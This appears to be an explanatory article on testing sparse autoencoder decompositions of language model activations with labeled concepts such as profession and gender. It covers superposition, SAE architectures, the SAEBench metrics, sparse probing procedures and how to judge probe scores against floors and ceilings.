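# Testing feature decompositions of language models with labeled concepts

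## Why labeled concepts stand in for the true features

Feature decomposition is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks compute internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything to a person. A decomposition rewrites each list as a sum of parts, in the hope that each part stands for something recognizable, such as that the text is in French, that the person it describes is a nurse, or that the city it mentions is in Japan. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and researchers have proposed many versions of it since 2023. They can't easily tell which version works best because nobody has a list of the parts that a language model really uses.

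Evaluators therefore use properties that people can label, and short biographies are a common source of them. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and labeled each with one of 28 occupations and the subject's gender. Their sample text describes a hypothetical nurse, Nancy Lee, who has years of experience in patient support. A language model processing this text probably represents both "nurse" and "woman", and a good decomposition should put the two in different parts.

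### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, called an activation, for each token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers.

Most work on decomposition assumes that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in this space. If "nurse" has the direction $f_1$ and "woman" the direction $f_2$, the activation $x$ on a token of Nancy Lee's biography contains some amount of each, along with amounts of other things:

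$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots$$

This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a property with its own direction is called a feature. Beyond that, "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents many more properties. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents the extra properties by letting directions overlap. This causes interference, where an active feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most tokens, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

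*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features whose unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the same readout gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

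Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They had a small network compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in a network designed to encourage it, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Superposition is also not inevitable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes it to architectures that permit it and describes attempts to design models whose features are easier to reach. For ordinary language models, superposition remains the standard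 working assumption. It explains why looking at the 2,304 coordinates one at a time is of little use, since each would mix many features.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a second, much smaller network that tries to find the overlapping directions from activations alone. It has many more units, called latents, than the activation has numbers. In its basic form it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D .$$

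The first formula is the encoder. Each latent takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds a bias, and is active only if the result is positive. The second is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength in $h$. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

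$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers actually want a small L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count has no useful gradient for training. The loss uses no labels, so if a latent for nurses appears, it is because it helps reconstruct activations with a small L1 penalty.

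The L1 penalty has two awkward side effects. Halving every latent's strength while doubling the length of every decoder column would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, so SAE trainers usually fix each column's length at 1. The penalty also makes latents too weak. With a single latent, a true strength of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-h)^2 + h$, which is smallest at $h = 1/2$. This shrinkage motivated several of the later designs. The architectures that researchers most often compare are these:

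- ReLU: the basic form above, with the L1 penalty.
- Gated: Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength, and penalize only the decision.
- P-anneal: Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, penalize $\sum_i h_i^p$ and lower $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a plain count.
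- TopK: the encoder keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no penalty; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) covers this design.
- BatchTopK: in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the encoder keeps the $n \times K$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens receive more latents than others.
- JumpReLU: Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalize L0 itself by approximating the missing gradient.
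- Matryoshka: the loss adds up the errors of nested dictionaries (the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on), which pushes general concepts into the early latents.
- Matching Pursuit: there is no encoder; the procedure picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

For years the usual evidence for a new architecture was a lower reconstruction error at the same L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which that evidence is worthless, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. Its dictionary could hold a separate direction for every activation, so each token would activate exactly one latent and the error would be zero. The word "surgery" would activate one latent in Nancy Lee's biography and a different one in another nurse's biography.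 Each latent would correspond to a single input, so none would represent nurses in general.

Actual dictionaries are finite, but optimizing for low L0 distorts them too. If an SAE has one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S", both must activate on the word "short". If the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction. The merged version therefore has a lower loss, but its "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", an exception that would be hard to guess. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

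Experimenters can measure the gap between reconstruction and recovery on artificial data, where they know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. The BatchTopK dictionary contained a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 true directions, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other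 three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

An explained variance of 71% is decent but not high, so these results leave open whether an SAE with near-perfect reconstruction would recover the true features. SAEs on language models do not reach near-perfect reconstruction either. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real activations explained about 85% of the variance. Nor do the language-model SAEs that reconstruct best always find the best features. In SAEBench's comparison, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than their rivals but separate concepts better.

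### Two substitutes for the answer key

The direct test would be to compare the dictionary with the model's true features and count the matches. Shi and colleagues point out that this works only in toy models, because their feature directions are explicit parameters. For a trained network, a researcher has to guess which properties of the input the model represents and then estimate a direction for each.

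One solution is to use toy models with planted features, like the one just described. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, decides how often each feature occurs, and adds the active ones to make artificial activations, so every feature's direction and occurrences are known. But these toy models don't closely resemble language models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) criticize many such experiments for having fewer than ten features, all independent of one another, and they try to be more realistic with a generator that has 16,384 features. Even so, its activations obey the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails where its assumptions hold exactly is very unlikely to work on a real model. An SAE that succeeds on the benchmark could still fail on a language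 model, which may break those assumptions.

The other way is to test on a real model, using labels for only some of its features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* explains that if researchers expect a good SAE to discover a particular feature, such as the sentiment of a text, they can check whether it is there. That work assembled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets to do this. The activations come from a real model, so they have its actual correlations and irregularities. But people have reliable labels for very few of the things a model might represent. SAEBench's sparse probing test covers 35 classification tasks, while its largest SAEs have about 65,000 latents. A test that picks the single best latent for each task therefore examines at most 35 of them, or about one in 1,900.

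A second difficulty, which more labels would not solve, is that a labeled concept is a human category and the model may not have a matching feature. The model could represent "nurse" as a blend of hospital vocabulary, caring work and a kind of qualification. An SAE that found those three separately would be right but would still score badly on "nurse". Karvonen, Wright and colleagues met this problem in a setting between the two substitutes, language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For chess, they could list all 768 combinations of piece and square and label each without error. They still warned that their metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions about which properties matter.

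One argument for testing with labeled concepts is that a decomposition can be useful without matching the true features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say in the Gated SAE paper that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if superposition turned out to be false. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model relies on gender needs latents that isolate gender, and labeled biographies test for that directly.

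The biographies suit this purpose because their two labels, occupation and gender, are correlated. The collectors took the occupation from each biography's opening sentence ("is a registered nurse") and removed that sentence from the text to classify. They inferred gender from pronouns, and acknowledged that this binary label leaves some people out. Some of the occupations have a strong gender imbalance, so a classifier that learns to recognize nurses can rely on signs of gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy still differed between men and women in the same occupation after first names and pronouns were deleted. An SAE has to separate these two distinct concepts without having seen a label for either.

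### Reading, changing and removing a concept

One way evaluators use a labeled concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on a handful of latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and measure how well it predicts the label. If one latent is enough to tell nurses from everyone else, the SAE has concentrated that information in one place. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the latent.

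To change a concept, evaluators overwrite some latents and run the rest of the model on the altered activation. In the RAVEL test, they copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still completing "people in Paris speak" with French. One of RAVEL's two sets of entities consists of Nobel laureates, with their field and gender among the attributes, though RAVEL does not use the biographies.

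An evaluator removes a concept by setting its latents to zero. Suppose a probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it also picks up gender. If zeroing a few gender latents makes the probe more accurate on a balanced set of biographies, those latents held information about gender but not profession. Karvonen and colleagues argue in *SAEBench* that removing a concept is a stricter test than changing it. Adjusting a few latents can alter a model's behavior even when the concept is spread over many others, but zeroing erases the concept only if the evaluator has found all of them. Their two removal tests are less strict in another respect, because they measure the effect on probes without running the rest of the language model.

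SAEBench gathers these tests into one suite of eight metrics, some of which need no labeled concept.

| Metric | What the evaluator does | Use of a labeled concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predicts a label from 1, 2 or 5 latents | Reads it |
| Feature absorption | Looks for words on which the main latents for a first letter fall short and others make up for them | Reads it |
| RAVEL | Swaps latent values between two entities and checks the model's completions | Changes it |
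| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroes the latents for an unwanted cue in a biased probe | Removes it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes one class's latents and compares the damage across all classes' probes | Removes it |
| Unlearning | Overwrites latents for hazardous biology with negative values, then sets the model exam questions on biology and on other subjects | Changes it |
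| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent and predict which texts activate it | None |
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how well the model still predicts the next token | None |

The SAEBench team also trained more than 200 SAEs on identical data, covering every architecture listed above except Matching Pursuit. The SAEs have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Most of the published comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Results on the tests that use labels were substantially different for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to Pythia-160M representing concepts such as professions less well. They also advise against averaging the eight scores into one, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and any choice of weights would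 be arbitrary.

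## Choosing concepts and checking that the model represents them

A decomposition can separate only the concepts that the model's activations contain, so even a perfect SAE will score badly on professions if the model barely represents them. Before scoring a decomposition, an evaluator therefore has to choose texts and labels, decide which of the model's activations to use, and measure how well simpler methods predict the same labels.

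### The datasets

The 35 tasks in SAEBench's sparse probing test come from five datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Short biographies | Profession |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | Product category; sentiment |
| Europarl | Proceedings of the European Parliament | Language of the text |
| GitHub | Source code | Programming language |
| AG News | News articles | Topic |

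Each task is a yes-or-no question about one class, such as whether an article is about sports. Karvonen and colleagues group the classes into sets of at most five, so that at least a fifth of the texts in every task are positive examples. A task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens. For code, they skip the first 150 characters of each file in a rough attempt to avoid license notices.

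The two removal tests, SCR and TPP, reuse the biographies and reviews. SCR needs two labels per text. For biographies, these are profession (professor or nurse, surgeon or psychologist) and gender, which is the unwanted cue. For reviews, they are product category (books or CDs, software or electronics) and sentiment, which is the unwanted cue. TPP needs one label with several classes, and uses five professions, including accountant and filmmaker, and five product categories. The absorption test uses tokens from the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. Each token's label is its first letter, so there can be no labeling errors.

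The 113 yes-or-no tasks in sae-probes cover a much wider range of concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected them for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) to compare probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes, and included some that they expected to be hard. The tasks include judging whether a headline made the front page, whether a named place is in Manhattan, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a tweet expresses worry and whether an IT support request concerns hardware. Twenty-one are about two-word phrases such as "blood pressure", and seven reuse SAEBench's reviews, code and news. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets have 1,945 examples on average.

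Some of these labels are doubtful. One task uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models classify 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Human checkers had earlier disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the true error rate is uncertain. If it is near 25%, a latent that tracked grammaticality perfectly would match only about 75% of the labels.

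Another task is to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task, although it fires mainly on punctuation. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) In this dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space.

The evaluator must also choose a layer and a token. SAEBench averages each latent over all the tokens of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a larger version of Gemma-2-2B, and chose layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. That choice may disadvantage SAEs. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's summary of its results, a reader pointed out that a model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not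 at the layer being tested. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related features, which a probe limited to a few latents can't do. The person who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made a big difference.

### The ceiling: what the activations contain

To find out whether the model represents a concept at all, evaluators train an ordinary probe on the raw activation $x$, with no limit on how many of its numbers the probe may use. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

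$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that the label applies. The probe's accuracy on new texts serves as a ceiling. If it can't tell dentists from accountants, there is little reason to expect a handful of latents to do so, and the evaluator should drop the concept or try another layer.

This ceiling is useful in practice, but a probe on SAE latents may exceed it. An SAE computes its latents from the activation $x$, so they can't hold information that $x$ lacks. But the encoder is nonlinear, so a probe on the latents may pick up a pattern that a linear probe on $x$ misses.

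Some SAEBench tests include a similar check. The absorption test trains a probe for each first letter and counts only the tokens that this probe classifies correctly, because it would be unfair to expect latents to detect what the probe can't. The unlearning test keeps only the exam questions that the model answers correctly regardless of the order of the answer options. Only one of the existing sets of unlearning questions could be used with Gemma-2-2B, because the model did too poorly on the others.

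A probe on raw activations can be accurate even if the model hasn't learned the concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained such probes on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and on the same network with random weights. The probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random network has learned nothing about professions or products, but its activations still depend on the input words, which are often enough to predict the label.

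### The floor: what the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how much simple properties of the input give away, and reading every probe score against that. Let $T$ be the quantity to predict, $O$ a simple description of the input, such as its spelling, and $I$ the full input. The floor and the ceiling are

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} .$$

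Each fraction is the share of the variance in $T$ that remains after one knows $O$ or $I$. The floor is thus the highest $R^2$ (share of variance explained) that any predictor could reach from the simple description alone. Garg calls the gap between the two the headroom. A probe on the model's activations with a score of $R_H^2$ recovers this share of it:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2} .$$

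Unlike the raw-activation ceiling, Garg's ceiling is how well the full input determines the concept in principle, whether or not the model has computed it. Garg can't estimate this for language models, because locating a city requires knowledge that isn't in its name, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1.

Garg applied this to published probes, using the inputs and labels the original researchers released. To estimate each floor, Garg trained several kinds of predictor on counts of short character or word sequences, without any language model. One probe predicts the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. A predictor that uses only spelling reaches 0.61, so the probe recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the headroom. The table compares this result with three others on Llama 2 models. The first two rows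 show $R^2$ and the last two show accuracy.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

The New York score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), so it is not evidence that the model has a map of the city. Place names there often contain a borough or a number, so spelling counts can help predict where a place is.

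The gender result is also inconclusive, but for a different reason. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording reveals the user's gender by design. The model may still represent its user's gender, but we can't establish that from these texts. Garg also warns that with so little headroom, a difference of a few points between probe and floor becomes a large percentage.

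The translation result suggests that when the floor is high, testing on a different kind of text from the training set can separate a concept from its usual wording. Within the sets of number comparisons ("larger than", "smaller than"), wording alone predicts whether a statement is true with 97–99% accuracy. A wording classifier trained on these sets falls to chance on translations, while the probe on activations still works.

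These percentages are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 can make the recovered share too low, while a better text classifier would raise the floor and so reduce the share. Garg tested the method on small networks trained to combine the results of simulated studies, where the floor and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When Garg changed the kind of studies, the data contained less information about the answer, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's $R^2$ fell too, from 0.64 to 0.40, but the recovered share was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the lower $R^2$ was not a sign that the network's representation had become worse.

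Several of the concepts used to evaluate SAEs must have high floors. Europarl's languages differ in their words and even their letters. In Bias in Bios, the gender labels come from pronouns, so a latent for "she" would predict them almost perfectly in any text that keeps its pronouns. That latent may well match a real feature of the model, and finding it should count in the SAE's favor, but the score would not show that the SAE has a broader latent for gender.

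### The same concepts in a smaller model

A concept that is suitable for one model may not be suitable for another. SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption gave different results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, whereas reconstruction quality followed the same trends in both models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage in SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. An evaluator who tested only Pythia-160M would have concluded that Matryoshka SAEs don't help separate profession from gender.

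Karvonen and colleagues' explanation, that the smaller model represents the concepts less well, is plausible, but the two models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Raw-activation probes offer a way to check the explanation by identifying concepts that both models represent well. If weak representation is the cause, the two models should give more similar results on those concepts.

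The same caution applies to sae-probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the tasks on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the example on the software package's PyPI page, *sae probes*, uses the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Some of the harder tasks may have a much lower ceiling on that model.

### One concept, several features

Even a concept that the model represents well may not have a feature of its own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the example of "is letter L", which a model might represent with one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l. Suppose an SAE finds both exactly, and the test set has 250 capital Ls, 250 lowercase ones and 500 other letters. A probe limited to one latent finds 250 of the 500 Ls and correctly rejects the 500 other letters, so its accuracy is 75%. An SAE that merged the two features into one latent would score 100%, although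 its dictionary matches the model less well.

Allowing the probe two latents solves the problem in this case, but the evaluator rarely knows the right number in advance. SAEBench's absorption test sets the number for each concept by adding latents to the probe one at a time. It counts a new latent as part of the concept if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples that it finds). With the capital-L latent alone, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2/3. Adding the lowercase latent raises F1 to 1, so the test counts both.

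When a latent doesn't match a label, it isn't always clear whether the problem is the label or the SAE. One sae-probes task asks whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", and Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detects this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was more active on the English version than on any of them. The latent is therefore excellent if the concept is the English phrase, but poor if the concept is the room. We can't tell from the labels whether the model has separate features for each language, which the SAE found correctly, or a general feature that the SAE missed.

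### The latents that no label reaches

The other limit is that labeled concepts test only a small part of a dictionary. At one latent per task, even the 113 sae-probes tasks cover less than 0.2% of a dictionary with 65,000 latents. Those latents aren't a random sample, because researchers choose concepts for which they can get labels.

A good SAE can score poorly because the evaluator chose a concept it left out. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench's 16,384 planted features, so at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. Suppose one such SAE recovers 4,000 features but not the one for filmmakers, while another recovers only 1,000, including the one for filmmakers. A test on filmmakers would rank the second SAE higher.

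Chanin accounts for rare features in the artificial setting by assuming that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. He uses the rest as negative controls, meaning that a better SAE should not score higher on them. With a language model, nobody knows which labeled concepts are too rare for a given dictionary to include, so a low score on a rare concept is weaker evidence against an SAE than a low score on a common one.

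## Testing whether a few latents predict a concept

If a probe on the whole activation can pick out nurses, sparse probing tests whether the SAE concentrates that information in a few latents or spreads it over hundreds. It does this by limiting the probe to k latents. SAEBench's version takes about three minutes per SAE once the activations are stored.

### The procedure

The evaluator splits the labeled texts into a training set and a test set, then follows five steps:

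1. Run the language model on every text, pass the activations through the SAE's encoder, and reduce the result to one number per latent per text, for example by averaging over tokens.
2. For each latent, compute how much its average differs between positive and negative training texts.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those k latents.
5. Measure how well it classifies the test texts.

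If $h_{j,i}$ is the strength of latent $i$ in text $j$, and $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative training texts, the score in step 2 is

$$d_i = \left| \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_{j,i} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_{j,i} \right| .$$

Suppose the concept is "nurse", the training set has eight biographies, and the SAE has three latents.

| Biography | Hospital latent | Surgery latent | Nursing latent |
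|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four nurses | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A surgeon | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A teacher, a lawyer and an accountant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in means, $d_i$ | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only the hospital latent. Four of the five people with a value of 4 are nurses, so the fitted probability for that value is 0.8, and the probe classifies all five as nurses. On test texts with the same pattern, it classifies seven of eight people correctly (87.5%). With k = 2, the probe can also use the surgery latent, with a negative weight. The formula $\sigma(h_{\text{hospital}} - h_{\text{surgery}} - 2)$ yields 0.88 for the nurses and 0.12 for everyone else, so the accuracy is 100%.

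The nursing latent would have scored 100% by itself, but it ranked last because its values are small. Averaging over tokens can easily produce small values. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "nurse", with a strength of 50, averages 0.5 over a 100-token text where the word appears once. A low score at k = 1 can therefore come from the ranking step, even when the dictionary contains the right latent.

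Trying every combination would avoid this problem, but 65,536 latents form about 2.1 billion pairs and far more sets of five. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues choose latents by the difference in means because earlier work found that it performs about as well as more complicated methods.

### How the test began with neurons

In that earlier work, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing before SAEs were common. They applied it to neurons, the individual units inside a language model's own layers. They probed for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

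Neurons were a reasonable place to look because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which is some reason to expect a feature to line up with a single neuron. That reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the activations that SAEs usually decompose. When Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench's probes directly on coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations, accuracy was only 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better.

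Some neurons matched a concept closely. One was active almost only on French text. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used this neuron by setting it to zero on every token and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore detect French very well even if the model barely depends on it, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

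Other concepts needed several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of superposition in an actual language model, where three neurons were all active on the phrase "social security" but each was also active on many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

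A probe can improve from k = 1 to a larger k for reasons other than superposition. A model might have a neuron for each sport but none for athletes in general, so a probe would need all the sport neurons to recognize athletes. It might also represent "living female soccer player" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. The first case is easy to distinguish from superposition, because only one of the sport neurons should be active for each athlete. The second is harder, because all three neurons are active together, as they would be under superposition.

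Precision and recall can help show whether a latent stands for something broader or narrower than the labeled concept. The hospital latent in the example above has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, which suggests that it stands for something broader than nurses. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French.

### From neurons to SAE latents

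Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the test to SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Instead of ranking the latents, they fitted a separate one-latent probe for every latent and kept the best. For each of their 61 datasets, the score is

$$\min_{i,w,b} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y) \log (1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)) \,\big],$$

where $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. The quantity being minimized is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. In the nurse example, the hospital latent's best cross-entropy is 0.31 and the surgery latent's is 0.60, while the nursing latent's can come as close to zero as one likes. This method therefore finds the latent that the difference in means overlooked.

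The value $z_i$ is the latent's value before the SAE sets all but the K largest to zero. A latent's score can therefore be high partly because of its values on texts where the SAE would have set it to zero.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and that both beat single coordinates of the raw activation. SAEs with more latents usually did better too. Scores for SAEs on GPT-4 improved during their training, even though it used no labels. This suggests that learning to reconstruct activations also brings latents closer to human concepts. But Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and wanted more and better tasks. They also warned that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model.

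*SPARC* (2025) applies the same test to images, using 432 labels for their contents. It gives as a baseline the cross-entropy of a probe that always outputs 0.5, which is log 2, or about 0.693. It also cautions that a difference in probe loss need not reflect a difference in interpretability.

### SAEBench and sae-probes

SAEBench goes back to ranking latents by their difference in means and reports accuracy for k = 1, 2 and 5. After publication, its developers added a second version, sae-probes, which builds on the tasks and methods of Kantamneni and colleagues.

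| | SAEBench's original version | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from five datasets | 113, from many sources |
| Tokens | Average over the text | Last token only, in the original study |
| Training texts per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 in the original study |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, tuned on held-out data |

A peculiarity of one dataset can affect every task drawn from it. For example, if biographies of a certain length favored one SAE, several of the 35 scores would shift together. Such effects are more likely to cancel out across 113 tasks from many sources.

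The choice of tokens affects which latents can predict a concept. With averaging, a latent that is active on the word "nurse" can help predict the concept wherever the word occurs. On the last token, a latent can do so only if the model has carried the information to the end of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token because most probing studies use it and because all the relevant context comes before it. Karvonen and colleagues tried both the average and the maximum over tokens, and chose the average because it was slightly more accurate.

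The L1 penalty shrinks the probe's weights and can set some to exactly zero, so a probe allowed 16 latents may use fewer. A poorly chosen penalty strength would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the SAE, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths on each task. With more than 128 training examples, they fitted the probe on 80% of them and chose the strength that did best on the other 20%.

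The two versions give noticeably different results for the same SAE. Chanin ran both on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Between k = 1 and k = 5, accuracy rose from 72% to 85% on the original version and from 76% to 80% on sae-probes. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared, though the versions differ in too many ways to tell from these figures which difference caused the gap. Chanin judged sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he examined and attributed this to its larger set of tasks and tuned penalty.

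The original version also does a poor job of distinguishing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell within a narrow range across architectures, dictionary sizes and values of L0. The best results at k = 1 came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU SAEs were the worst at preserving the model's predictions.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses the 35 tasks and the same three values of k, and adds a probe on all the latents. The added probe makes a low score easier to interpret. If the probe on all latents does well and the probe on one latent does badly, the SAE has kept the information but spread it across several latents. If both do badly, the SAE may have lost the information.

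### Do SAEs make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know if SAEs help with a practical task, and chose probing because it seemed a good candidate. An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-9B has to find the right combination of thousands of numbers, which is hard with few examples or unreliable labels. If SAE latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that selects among them should need less data and be less affected by unreliable labels.

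As baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. In preliminary tests, dictionary size hardly mattered, while a larger L0 and a larger k both improved the probes. They therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0, in three sizes from 16,000 to a million latents, and gave the probes 16 or 128 latents.

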